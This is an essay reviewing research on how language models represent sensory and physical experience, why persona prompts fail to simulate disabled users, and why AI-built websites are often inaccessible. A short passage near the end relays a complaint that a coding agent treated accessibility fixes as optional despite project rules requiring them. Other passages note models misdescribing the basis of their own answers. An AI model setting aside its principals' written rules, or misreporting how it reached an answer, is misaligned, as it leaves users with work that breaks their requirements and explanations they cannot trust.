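Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most sighted people said the parrot had the odd shape, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half the blind participants said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The same reasoning led 55% of the blind participants to say sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most sighted people said sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales,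 but these are too fine to see easily. Inference works badly for colour, because swans, sheep and polar bears are all white but have little else in common.

Locke would have explained the result differently. Blind people know shapes by touch, so the word "round" reminds them of something they have felt, whereas "white" doesn't. Kim and colleagues could not rule this out. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* offers some indirect support for this explanation. In that study, blind people used gestures less often than sighted people to represent animals and objects that people do not handle, but equally often to represent objects that people do handle.

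Blind people know more about colour than the way they sorted animals suggests. Barratt's *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021) describes three later experiments by Kim and others. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and two books to be different colours. They also made similar judgments about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems used for power, which no participant could have known about beforehand. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) reports Bedny's conclusion that conversation teaches people more about how colour works than about what colour particular things are.

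For design, the general understanding is often more useful. A blind designer who knows why stop signs are all one colour can work out that a warning button shouldn't look like the button next to it. Like a sighted designer, she would still need to look up which colour means danger in a particular country.

However, people can know a fact about colour without using it in their reasoning. In a study by Connolly and others, most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables very accurately. But according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, they did not use colour when the researchers asked them to sort the same foods into groups. They may have had no reason to, since colour is of little use to a blind cook. Still, if Dreyfus is right, we should expect people to leave a fact out of their own reasoning when nothing in their lives makes it matter,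 even if they can state it when asked.

The task in another experiment was closer to a designer's. In *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, 18 blind and 18 sighted people judged how likely an observer was to notice features of another person from near or far, after a long or brief look. The groups agreed on which features are easiest to see, for example that hair colour is easier than eye colour, and both expected the observer to learn more from close up. The blind participants varied more in their judgments. Many could probably tell a museum that its labels were too far from visitors, but relying on one person's estimate of the right distance would be unwise.

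Jackson's Mary could still rightly be surprised when she leaves the room. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes brain research that found colour knowledge derived from language in both blind and sighted people. Only people who had seen colour also had knowledge of it derived from the senses, but blind people can do a great deal without that.

### What language models know about the senses and movement

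People who are blind from birth still have hands, ears and sighted friends who can answer their questions. A model trained only on text has none of these, though it has far more text. By one estimate, a person would need 20,000 years to read the text OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. They put the question to blind people, sighted people and a version of GPT-4 that they describe as text-only. Half the objects were things that people make colourful for a reason, such as fairy-tale books, and half were things like instruction manuals. All three gave more colours to the first half, by similar margins. The blind participants' answers correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average. GPT-4's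 answers correlated with both groups' at 0.50.

The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, so the researchers could also compare participants on how much more colourful they thought one object was than the other. On this measure, GPT-4's answers correlated more strongly with those of the blind participants (0.60) than with those of the sighted ones (0.23, not statistically significant). But GPT-4 explained its answers as a sighted person would. A blind participant explained that bright colours in a fairy-tale book catch a child's attention, whereas GPT-4 wrote of instruction manuals, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". It had never seen a manual, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it arrived at the number.

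GPT-4 can also state more individual facts than most people can, including that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it understands why things have the colours they do or recalls them from an enormous memory. The difference would matter most for unfamiliar objects, whose colours it would not have memorised.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) looked beyond colour. It compared people's ratings of thousands of English words, taken from two large collections, with ratings of the same words by four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini. Some questions were about a word's general character, such as how pleasant or exciting it is. Others, which covered 4,442 words that appear in both collections, were about how much people experience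 a word through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, or through actions with five parts of the body. At first the models replied that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each word instead.

By the simplest measure, rank correlation, GPT-4 and people put the words in almost the same order of pleasantness (0.93). They agreed less about how much each word involves touch (0.76) or actions with the hands and arms (0.66).

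But people also disagree about such things, so Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agree with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| What the questions were about | GPT-4 | All four models together |
|---|---|---|
| General character (7 questions) | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses (6 questions) | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
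| Movement (5 questions) | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

This test is easier to pass than it sounds. A model that always gave the average of many people's opinions would agree with each of them more than they agree with one another, because averaging cancels out individual quirks. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes. Judging by the sizes of the differences, the two senses GPT-4 failed on were hearing and smell, and it did about as well as a person on sensations inside the body, which include hunger and pain. The other three models failed on every sense.

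The last comparison combined ratings from several questions. A word's six sensory ratings form a profile, and the researchers calculated the distance between each pair of profiles. Pasta should be closer to noodles than to roses, even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. The researchers then correlated each model's distances with each person's. On this measure, agreement for OpenAI's models was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for general character, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. So both companies' models did badly on movement, but their results on the senses varied considerably by model.

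Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of pairs of colours, musical notes, tastes or other sensations, with three examples of people's ratings, and asked how similar each pair was. GPT-4's answers about pitch correlated with people's at 0.92. The models also rated notes exactly an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do. The best correlations were high for loudness and colour too, but lower for speech consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and the sound of different instruments (0.42).

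A low correlation may be partly due to disagreement among the human raters. For consonants, Marjieh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.46 between the ratings of one half of their raters and the other, so GPT-4 could hardly have done better. They had no such figure for taste or instruments.

GPT-4 also picked up differences between languages. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and when the researchers asked GPT-4 to name colours in Russian, it divided the blues much as Russian speakers do. But in English it chose "turquoise" for 46 of 330 colours, while people mostly chose it for 15.

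The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. People have written a great deal about octaves, and the codes used for colours specify how much red, green and blue each one contains, so a model can compare two colours by comparing numbers. No such code exists for the taste of quinine. Marjieh and colleagues did not test movement, where Xu and colleagues found the models weakest.

The papers disagree about whether training on images explains GPT-4's advantage over earlier models. Xu and colleagues treat GPT-4 and Gemini as models that learned from images as well as text. They found that GPT-4 improved more on GPT-3.5 when a question had more to do with vision, and this relationship explained 70% of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM 2, the figure was 26%. Marjieh and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4's advantage over the other models was about as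 large for pitch and taste as for colour. Images can't explain the advantage for pitch and taste, so they credit GPT-4's richer training text. The companies disclosed too little about training to settle the disagreement, and Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text.

Two further results weaken the case that training on images helps. Xu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, did about as well as GPT-4. And in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than those of GPT-4o, a later model that OpenAI trained on sound as well as images. Images probably teach a model something about how things look, but these comparisons can't show how much.

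The main results in both papers come from models that are now about three years old or more. Xu and colleagues collected GPT-4's answers in May and June 2023, and Marjieh and colleagues finished their manuscript that June. Models have improved a lot since then, so the sizes of the gaps are probably out of date. The results are better evidence of the minimum a model can learn from text than of the maximum. They may also still indicate which subjects are hard to learn from text, since that depends partly on what people write about.

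### What people leave out of their writing

People seldom mention what their readers already know. Hauptman and colleagues cite research by Liu and others, which found that writers name an object's colour more often when the colour is unusual. Writers have more reason to specify "green banana" than "yellow banana", and some smaller language models learned the wrong colour as a result. This could also help explain why half the blind participants did not call bananas yellow. In a reply to Kim and colleagues, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) similarly argued that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals.

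Movement may be an even better example. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do badly on it partly because people rarely describe how they move. A soup recipe lists steps such as chopping three onions and draining the potatoes, but leaves out standing for 40 minutes, gripping a knife and carrying a heavy pot of boiling water to the sink. For a cook with arthritis, these may be the hardest parts of making the soup.

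Text contains some of this information, because people with arthritis write about kitchens too. But they write about them outside recipes, and a model that has learned from both kinds of writing has to connect them when someone asks only for a soup recipe. A cook with sore hands makes the connection as soon as she picks up the pot. A model will probably make it too if the person asking mentions her arthritis, but it is more likely to miss it if she doesn't think to mention it.

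Other needs are missing because the people who have them write little. A baby can't write, and neither can many people with advanced dementia or severe intellectual disabilities. Others write in languages that are rare online. Xu and colleagues tested only English, and Marjieh and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to languages that are rare in the training text. Bad design also keeps some of the people it harms from getting online.

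Much of what a model learns about such people therefore comes from relatives and professionals who do not have the need themselves. The same was true of most of the physicians who rated disabled people's quality of life. More text of the same kind would not correct their mistakes. If a nurse writes that a man with dementia had a settled night when he was in pain and couldn't tell her, a model trained on her notes will learn that he was comfortable.

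## Can an AI model answer as a person with different senses?

Language models have learned a lot about low vision from text, so a developer might hope to test with one instead of with customers who have low vision. She would give it a screenshot of the booking form with a persona prompt like "You have low vision" and ask whether it can read the date field. She wouldn't have to recruit anyone, and she could repeat the test whenever she changed the form.

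User studies are slow and expensive compared with asking a language model. For *Not There Yet*, Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025) paid 40 people with low vision $20 each to describe pictures and answer questions about them, which took 70 minutes on average. A doctoral project in Munich, described in bidt's *Shen Hu*, aims to find barriers in software cheaply and on a large scale by using language models to simulate people with various disabilities. The savings are worthwhile only if the models answer roughly as those people would.

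### GPT-4o as a person with low vision

Natalie and colleagues used their participants' answers to test this. Each participant had looked at 10 to 25 pictures, such as a living room or a plate of food, and answered six multiple-choice questions about each. They got 60% right on average, with individual scores ranging from 0 to 99%. The researchers then gave the same pictures to the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and told it to answer as each participant.

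When answering as a sighted assistant, GPT-4o gave the same answer as the participant 59% of the time. Telling it the participant's diagnosis didn't change that figure, and neither did adding the participant's own account of how shapes, colours and movement looked. GPT-4o sometimes wrote that it couldn't make out details and then described them anyway, including contrasting colours that might be food and a background that might be tiles.

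Agreement rose to 70% when the prompt also included the participant's answers about one other picture. Those answers can show whether someone makes out most things or almost nothing, and a crude rule could use that by giving the right answer for the first kind of person and "I can't tell" for the second. The researchers didn't test such a rule, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o had begun to simulate the participant's sight. They concluded that models could complement research with real users but not replace it.

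Colour blindness should be easier to imitate, because reference works list what colour-blind people see in standard tests. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) used Ishihara plates, which hide a number in a pattern of coloured dots. On one plate, people with normal colour vision see an 8, while red-blind and green-blind people usually see a 3. All six models in the study could explain the test and define the types of colour blindness.

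GPT-4o read 90.5% of the plates as a person with normal colour vision would. When the prompt said it was red-blind, it gave the right number for only 4 of the 17 plates on which red-blind people see a number. When the prompt said it was green-blind, it got only 1 of 17 right, and everyone sees a 12 on that plate. No model exceeded 24% for either condition, even when the prompt described the condition or included an example. GPT-4o's failure is the most informative because the other five models were much smaller than today's best, and some could hardly read the plates.

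### Three ways to put the question

Newer models follow a persona more closely. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) tested three of them (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol) and up to 11 open models, which anyone can download.

Chen distinguishes three kinds of answer that a designer could easily confuse. Suppose the designer wants to know what people with 20/165 vision can recognise in a photograph. They must stand 20 feet away to see what most people see from 165 feet. For a persona answer, the model gets the clear photo and a prompt stating that its own vision is 20/165, and it names the object. For a changed-image answer, the model gets no persona and names the object in a photo blurred to match 20/165 vision. For an estimate, the model answers as itself and predicts how well a group of people with 20/165 vision would do.

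Chen also held personas to a standard that earlier studies had lacked. A persona may improve a model's predictions simply because it contains a useful fact, such as an eye-chart result. To test whether the role-play itself added anything, Chen compared each persona's predictions with either the simplest prediction from the same facts or those of the same model without a persona.

### Describing blur and showing it

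Four people with normal sight named the objects in greyscale photos at eight levels of blur, seeing each photo for a fifth of a second. Chen later gave 14 models the same task.

| Kind of answer | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persona answer | The clear photo and a statement that the model's own sight was poor | No effect on accuracy in any of the 14 models |
| Changed-image answer | The blurred photo | Accuracy fell in all 14, and in seven of them by as much as people's |
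| Estimate | A question about how accurately people with each level of sight would name the objects | The three frontier models predicted 80%, 82% and 98% of people's loss |

At the most severe level, equivalent to 20/940 vision, people could only guess. Models given only a written description of this blur named 84 to 98% of the photos correctly. They reported less confidence, but their answers hardly changed. Chen tried giving Gemini eight examples of people's answers and telling it to reason step by step, but neither helped.

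To find out why, Chen examined some of the open models with a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that checks what information a model's internal numbers contain. The probe could identify the object as well with the persona as without it, whereas blurring the photo itself removed most of the information. In four models, the probability of the correct answer stayed at about 95% with the persona but fell to between 5 and 10% when the photo was very blurry. Other text could change the answers, and an instruction to name a different object changed 82 to 99% of them.

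The persona therefore left these models with everything they needed to recognise the object. Blindfolds imitated blindness more closely, because the sighted students who wore them couldn't see, but those students still drew the wrong conclusions about blind people.

### Copying the eye chart

Chen's next test used published measurements of 56 real people with low vision. Each persona included one person's diagnosis, their sensitivity to contrast and the smallest letters they could identify on an eye chart. The model then had to copy out 24 sentences as that person would when reading them in smaller and smaller print. Chen displayed every sentence at a legible size and gave the print size as a number, so a model could fail only because of the persona.

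The simple rule here was that people can read sentences in print as small as the smallest letters they can identify. Its predictions were off by an average of one and a half lines on an eye chart, but no persona was more accurate. The three frontier models copied every sentence when they had no persona. When given one, they stopped copying at or near the eye-chart figure in the prompt, and Gemini stopped within one line of it for 50 of the 56 readers.

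Copying that figure gives wrong answers for people with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina. They may be able to identify single letters but not read sentences in the same size. Although the prompt gave their diagnosis, all three frontier models answered as if these people could read smaller print than they actually could, so a designer who relied on the personas would make her text too small for them. A simple regression on the same three facts gave some indication of who read worse than their eye-chart result suggested (a correlation of 0.38), but the models' answers did not do so reliably (0.20 at most).

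Altering the image worked less well here than in the blur test. Chen filtered the sentences to remove the detail each reader could not see. Five of seven models then came close to the right print size on average, but their predictions for individual readers were one to two chart lines further off than the simple rule's. The filter used only eye-chart acuity and contrast sensitivity, which don't capture damage to the centre of vision.

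Altered text may still be useful for checking a design against a typical level of sight. *VI-OCR* describes a tool that degrades text and uses a model to judge whether people with a given loss of acuity and contrast could read it. Some models read better than people did, but the best, including versions of Qwen and Gemini, performed much like them. Legge et al. (2026), in *Assessment of newly designed fonts for visual accessibility*, found that simulated low vision affected nine of 11 text-reading models much as it affected people, though only two also reflected the differences between fonts. Both studies compared models with people looking at text under simulated low vision, so the models were standing in for a designer wearing simulation glasses, a more modest task than standing in for a customer who has low vision.

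The models showed a similar pattern of copying in Chen's colour test. They had to arrange 15 coloured caps in order of hue, a task on which colour-blind people make mistakes that reveal their type of colour blindness. Chen gave the models 20 random layouts for each of three types. Anyone who knows the theory can work out the order each type would produce and score 60 out of 60.

Opus scored 44, Gemini 37 and Sol 13 when given a persona that named the type of viewer. Opus and Gemini got all 20 layouts right for green-blind viewers, but for red-blind viewers Opus got only seven right and Gemini two, mostly because they repeated the green-blind order. When Chen removed the persona and changed the colours to match what each type of viewer sees, the three models scored between 54 and 59.

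### The viewers who disagreed about subtitles

Sight is a hard case for personas because the model has to answer without information it already has. Preferences might be easier, since the model only has to choose differently. To test this, Chen used an earlier study of subtitles with about 90 viewers per task. Some viewers were hearing speakers of English, Polish or Spanish, and others were deaf or hard of hearing. Each persona gave one viewer's language, age, gender, hearing and level of English.

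All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line to three-line subtitles, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English viewers. Every AI persona preferred two lines, so the personas did not reproduce the difference between the groups. Because the sample of 19 is small, up to about 15% of deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers might choose differently, but that is still far below the 48% of hearing English viewers who did.

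The models also chose two lines when given no persona. This default happened to match the deaf viewers' preference, and the models were wrong about the hearing viewers. A designer who tested only a deaf persona would have seen it choose two lines and concluded that the method worked.

In seven of the other group comparisons that Chen could fairly test, the groups of people clearly differed, and no persona reproduced any of those differences. For example, bad line breaks caused more difficulty for Spanish viewers than for English ones. The frontier models didn't detect when subtitles ran faster, so they couldn't be used to find out whether a deaf viewer can keep up.

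The personas also failed to reproduce differences between individual viewers. Viewers had chosen between two ways of splitting a subtitle, one of which kept a phrase together on one line. Some chose that version for 23% of the frames and others for all of them, and each person was fairly consistent. The personas made almost identical choices regardless of whom they described. The stated facts didn't predict who preferred what, so it would be unfair to count this as a fault in the personas.

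A viewer's own past choices did help the models. When Chen gave them ten of a person's choices, they predicted the other 20 with 72 to 76% accuracy, about the same as a simple statistical predictor using the same ten (74%). Removing the persona made no difference as long as the choices remained.

In the study by Natalie and colleagues, examples alone did not help, and GPT-4o needed both an example and information about the participant's vision. The two studies' tasks and models differed too much to say why. But in both studies, a description alone failed, and the improvement depended on answers the person had actually given. Natalie and colleagues estimate that collecting the minimum takes about 15 minutes per person. That is much less than a full user study, but a designer still has to find disabled people and ask them.

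### Predicting mistakes without making them

The estimates in the blur test show that the models had learned much about how poor sight affects people, even though their persona answers didn't reflect it. Chen found the same with visual illusions, such as two lines, one of which looks longer because of the shapes at its ends. In their own answers, Opus showed 1% of the effect that the illusions had on 256 people, Sol 8% and Gemini 20%. When Chen asked the models what percentage of adults would choose each line or shape, Opus's estimates implied 76% of the human effect, Sol's 65% and Gemini's 85%.

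Knowing about people is therefore a different ability from answering as them. A model can predict that most people with 20/165 vision will miss a label that the model itself reads easily. But if the developer tells the model that it has low vision and asks whether it can read the label, the answer will probably be yes, because the model can. She would do better to ask what share of people with that level of sight could read it.

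An estimate can still be badly wrong. Gemini and Sol predicted almost no effect for one illusion that strongly misleads people, and Gemini and Opus overestimated a weak one by a factor of four to five. Nothing in the answers distinguished these estimates from the good ones, so Chen could identify them only by comparing them with data from people. Estimates were also less accurate for single photos, where they captured 42 to 74% of people's loss from blur, than for whole levels of blur. A developer usually asks about one particular label, which is the harder kind of question.

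One persona did produce human-like mistakes. When the prompt described Gemini as a young adult, its illusion effect rose from 20% to 84% of the human level, and it tended to err on the same images as people. Chen attributes this to Gemini recalling which way people err and answering accordingly. Telling it an age did not reproduce the measured differences between age groups, and the young-adult persona barely affected Opus or Sol. A persona's answer may therefore sometimes be an estimate of what people would say, presented as the persona's own perception, and a designer can't tell when this is happening.

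### An agent without a mouse

Someone testing a booking form has to use it as well as look at it. Computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing, can do this. For *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks in Windows, such as putting a frying pan in an online shopping basket or making a chart. They also gave the tasks to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025.

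| Who did the tasks | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99.1% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision people | about 85% | 211 seconds |
| Agent with mouse and keyboard | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Agent with keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds |
| Agent with the screen magnified to 150% | 28.3% | 1,072 seconds |

The researchers imposed these restrictions instead of only describing them, and the agent's performance fell, as it had with blurred photos. But the agent with only a keyboard worked differently from blind people. It could still see the whole screen, and it couldn't use the screen reader's announcements. It used about half as many keyboard shortcuts as the blind and low-vision participants and typed about three and a half times as many characters.

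Those participants often repeated an action to make sure it had worked, and looked for a confirmation such as "Saved". The agent often did everything except the last step, pressing Save. After a mistake, it tended to start again, while people usually corrected the latest step. Some people moved through a page one item at a time and others jumped around it with shortcuts, so a single agent could not have represented them all.

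For software testing, the agent's most worrying behavior was bypassing the interface. It completed some tasks by typing long commands, whereas blind participants went to the relevant part of the interface and explored the options. An agent that avoids a menu won't discover that the menu doesn't work with a keyboard. A more capable agent might be even better at avoiding menus, so progress since 2025 won't necessarily make agents better substitutes for disabled testers.

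The human recordings did reveal a barrier. When asked to record part of the screen, all eight sighted people managed it by dragging the mouse. All eight blind and low-vision people failed, because doing it without a mouse required complicated shortcuts they didn't know.

The comparison is weaker for magnification. Only one participant used both a magnifier and a screen reader, and the researchers left that person out of their analysis of how blind and low-vision people worked. The experiment therefore shows that magnification hampered the agent, but gives little evidence of whether the agent struggled as a person using a magnifier would.

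Running the agent under all three conditions cost about $3,060. Participants earned $30 an hour, so the 40.4 hours of recordings cost roughly $1,200 in pay, not counting preparation or the researchers' time. Prices vary widely between models, but an agent that takes a screenshot after every step costs far more than a persona that answers one question.

### Longer personas and visible assumptions

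Chen's personas were short and followed a template, and Chen suggests testing richer ones. These might help with preferences, since a longer description could include something relevant. They seem less promising for sight, since GPT-4o ignored even participants' detailed accounts of what they saw, although a newer model might make better use of them. Using a language model to write richer personas could also introduce stereotypes, which model-written personas often rely on, according to research cited in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025).

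Some of Chen's human groups were very small, including the four people in the blur test and four blue-blind viewers. Such small groups make it less certain that seven models lost as much accuracy as people in general would. They matter less for the finding that the personas failed, because at the most severe level of blur people were guessing while the models got nearly everything right. The people in the blur test also had normal sight, and someone who has had blurred vision for years may recognise more than they did in a fifth of a second.

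A defender of simulated users could reply that a simulation doesn't have to see badly as long as it fails as often as people do. If a model estimates that 30% of people with a certain level of sight can read a label, a program could make its simulated users fail 70% of the time. Chen accepts that such a rule could reproduce a group's errors. But the rule would be only as accurate as the model's estimate, and it wouldn't show which people fail.

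*NeuroDivSim* (Beckefeld and Detjen, 2026) presents a tool for designers who want to consider differences in attention, memory and reading without simulating a person. In the paper's example, a traveller books a hotel from a noisy office. A language model breaks the booking into steps and rates things like the amount of text and the background noise from 0 to 100. The designer checks and corrects these ratings. The tool then uses a fixed calculation, without further use of the language model, to work out how the booking would go under different assumptions about the traveller's mind.

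With settings based on research into attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the booking took a simulated 399 seconds, compared with 373 for the generic settings. The tool traced some of the difficulty to the search form and suggested marking the required fields and checking entries as the traveller types. The designer can see which assumption led to each suggestion, change it and run the calculation again, which she can't do with a persona that only describes the form as confusing.

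But a designer who doesn't have ADHD may be no better than the tool at judging whether its figure for attention is right. Beckefeld and Detjen chose the numbers by judgement and did not calibrate them against people's behaviour. Ten people with experience in software or design tried an early version and rated it highly, but their ratings are no better evidence of its accuracy than the couples' confidence was of theirs. The two researchers warn that precise-looking scores could encourage "accessibility theater", and present the tool as a way to decide what to examine before testing with real users. The estimate of 26 extra seconds might prompt a designer to ask people with ADHD about the search form, but it is not evidence of how long those people would take.

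## How well do AI models serve physical and sensory needs?

A persona prompt rarely makes a model answer as a disabled person would, but most people use AI for things other than role-play. They ask it for advice, have it write a booking form, or point a phone at a railway station and ask where the lift is. In each case, the model may overlook a need until someone mentions it, or may fail to meet the need even then. A reminder is enough only if the model has the knowledge to meet the need, so it helps to know whether a failure came from an oversight or from missing knowledge.

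### Advice that covers five or six disabilities out of nine

Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, put 35 questions to 17 language models. One was "How can workplaces become more accessible and welcoming to people with disabilities?" The researchers divided disabilities into nine categories and measured how many of them each answer covered. For a question *q*,

coverage(*q*) = (1/*k*) × Σ *I*(*q*, *d*)

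where *k* is the number of categories (nine) and *I*(*q*, *d*) is 1 if the answer covers category *d* and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that mentions mobility, hearing and mental health therefore scores 3/9, or 0.33. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 0.638, which is 5.7 of the nine categories (0.638 × 9). The lowest, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, averaged 3.9.

The gaps were far from random, as GPT-4.1's answers show.

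| Category | Answers that mentioned it (of 35) | Answers that gave several details (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 32 | 12 |
| Mobility | 31 | 10 |
| Hearing | 28 | 3 |
| Learning disorders, such as dyslexia | 24 | 2 |
| Neurological disorders, such as epilepsy | 23 | 1 |
| Autism and ADHD | 22 | 1 |
| Mental health | 18 | 0 |
| Genetic and developmental disorders, such as Down syndrome | 14 | 0 |
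| Speech | 9 | 1 |

No model mentioned speech in more than 12 of its 35 answers. An employer who followed such advice might install ramps and buy screen readers but leave an intercom as the only way to get through the front door.

The questions were all about accessibility, so they test which disabled people a model's answers cover when the user doesn't specify a disability, not whether the answers cover disabled people without being prompted. Models usually default to someone who is blind, deaf or unable to walk.

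The test had several weaknesses. Dash and colleagues capped each answer at 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. An answer covering all nine categories would have had little more than 40 words for each, so the cap may explain some of the lack of detail, but not why speech got less attention than vision. GPT-4.1 also drafted the questions, was one of the models tested, and judged all the answers. A second judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, agreed with it fairly well about coverage (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but it was also being tested. Neither judge's ratings could show whether the advice would work for the people it mentioned.

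Model size made little difference. A Llama model with about one billion parameters scored 0.581, and a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion scored 0.533. The larger model almost certainly has more information about stammering, so the score probably reflects what a model tends to mention more than the information it has.

Dash and colleagues told four fairly small models to answer as accessibility experts and to cover all nine categories where relevant. Coverage rose by only 0.03 to 0.05, less than half a category per answer, which suggests that habit isn't the whole problem. However, the models may have followed the list poorly or judged some categories irrelevant to some questions, which the prompt allowed. All 17 models in the study are now old, and today's would probably make better use of a list.

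Models can also answer poorly when a question names a disability. Dash and colleagues cite AccessEval, a set of paired questions used to test 16 open models. The models gave more misinformation when the question concerned disability. The problem was worst in finance and healthcare, and in questions about speech and hearing.

### What coding agents build by default

In 2024, Aljedaani and colleagues reported that 84% of the websites made with ChatGPT in their study had accessibility problems. Coding agents, which plan, write and test software largely by themselves, have since taken over much of that work. For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026), Huq, Haider and colleagues had three such agents build 90 websites using four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and all 90 had accessibility problems. The newer websites were more complex and were tested more thoroughly,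 so the higher figure doesn't mean AI has got worse since 2024.

The agents built course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals with charts. The prompts described what each website should do but didn't mention accessibility, as most users' prompts wouldn't. A program then worked through typical tasks on each website, such as adding a recipe, while three automated checkers looked for violations of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The checkers found faults in an average of 80 elements per website, although 80 of the 90 websites passed every test of their features.

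Every website had text with too little contrast against its background. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, some fields or menus lacked a reliable label, the same fault that stops a blind customer from choosing a date on the airline's form. In 25 of the 30 travel journals, the charts had faults that could keep a screen reader from conveying their content.

Huq and colleagues could read summaries of the agents' reasoning for 81 of the websites, and accessibility was mentioned at least once for 39 of them. The agents used almost half their actions to check their work, but they didn't check accessibility in any of the 90 cases. An agent doesn't need sight to check whether its text is too pale, because a short program can calculate the contrast ratio from two colour codes.

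AI-written pages may still be better than the ones people write. Huq and colleagues cite earlier studies that found AI code slightly more accessible than human code. AIMAC's *Science*, part of a benchmark called the AI Model Accessibility Checker, reports an average of 13.4 faults on AI-written science pages and 45.0 on real science websites. The two figures come from different checking programs, though, so the true gap could be much smaller. However, *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* notes that WebAIM, in its 2026 survey of a million home pages, named AI-assisted coding as a likely contributor to the year's rise in errors. Both findings could be true if AI makes fewer mistakes per element but encourages developers to put many more elements on a page.

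### Missing knowledge or a default user?

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* helps show whether models lack knowledge about accessibility or fail to apply it unprompted. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote pages and components such as checkbox groups, with different amounts of guidance.

| Guidance the model received | Samples that passed every automated check |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
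| One line: "All output MUST be accessible." | 37% |
| A basic set of instructions | 60% |
| A detailed guide with checklists | 82% |
| The same guide, then a turn to review its own work | 86% |

The one-line instruction contains no information about accessibility. It tripled the pass rate, so about 25 in every 100 samples must have failed by default even though the model already knew enough to pass. The detailed guide's effect is harder to interpret because the guide supplies expert knowledge as well as a reminder. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed only 8% of the time without guidance but did better than any other model with the guide, so poor default performance is weak evidence of what a model can do.

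*Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs* (Calò, Gurita and De Russis, 2026) also suggests that knowledge isn't the main problem. The researchers looked for labels that satisfy an automated checker because they exist, but give a blind visitor almost no information, such as a link that reads only "Read more". Three older models wrote 300 interfaces and then judged them, reporting 541 such faults. (A graph in the paper shows about twice as many.) When the researchers planted faults of this kind, the same models caught 80 to 92% of them, so they could recognise most bad labels when asked to look for them, even though they had written many themselves.

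The models may have been better at finding planted faults than natural ones. Four human experts who judged 324 elements often disagreed, for example about whether "Submit" is clear enough on a page with a single form. None of this shows which labels would hinder a blind visitor.

Stronger models do not always produce more accessible pages, which suggests that lack of knowledge is not what limits them. AIMAC tested 37 models in January 2026 without giving them accessibility guidance, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then one of Google's best, came last. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. AIMAC suggests that models may be making pages more visually appealing but less accessible. In the experiment by Huq and colleagues, telling a model to reason harder made no significant difference.

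Fairchild, in *AI-generated accessibility, an update*, blames the training data. Most websites are inaccessible, so a model that learns from them learns to write inaccessible code. On this view, a model can end up designing for a sighted customer with a mouse without picturing one, just by imitating developers who did. This explanation fits the results well, although none of these studies tested it by changing a model's training data.

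Sometimes a reminder isn't enough because the model gives the need too little weight. Gustafson, in *LLM biased against accessible code (Claude Code issue #56079)*, relays a user's complaint that Anthropic's coding agent treated accessibility fixes as optional although the project's written rules required them. The user noted that the model did well at reviewing code for accessibility. This is one anecdote, and the model's own account of its priorities is weak evidence of why it behaved that way. But the case resembles that of the airline team that knows how to fix its calendar and launches it without the fix.

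### Repairs that break something else

Huq and colleagues also tried to improve the agents with "skills", files of instructions and tools that an agent can load when they seem relevant. They rebuilt 24 of the websites with a general accessibility skill, and again with a skill that included programs for checking contrast.

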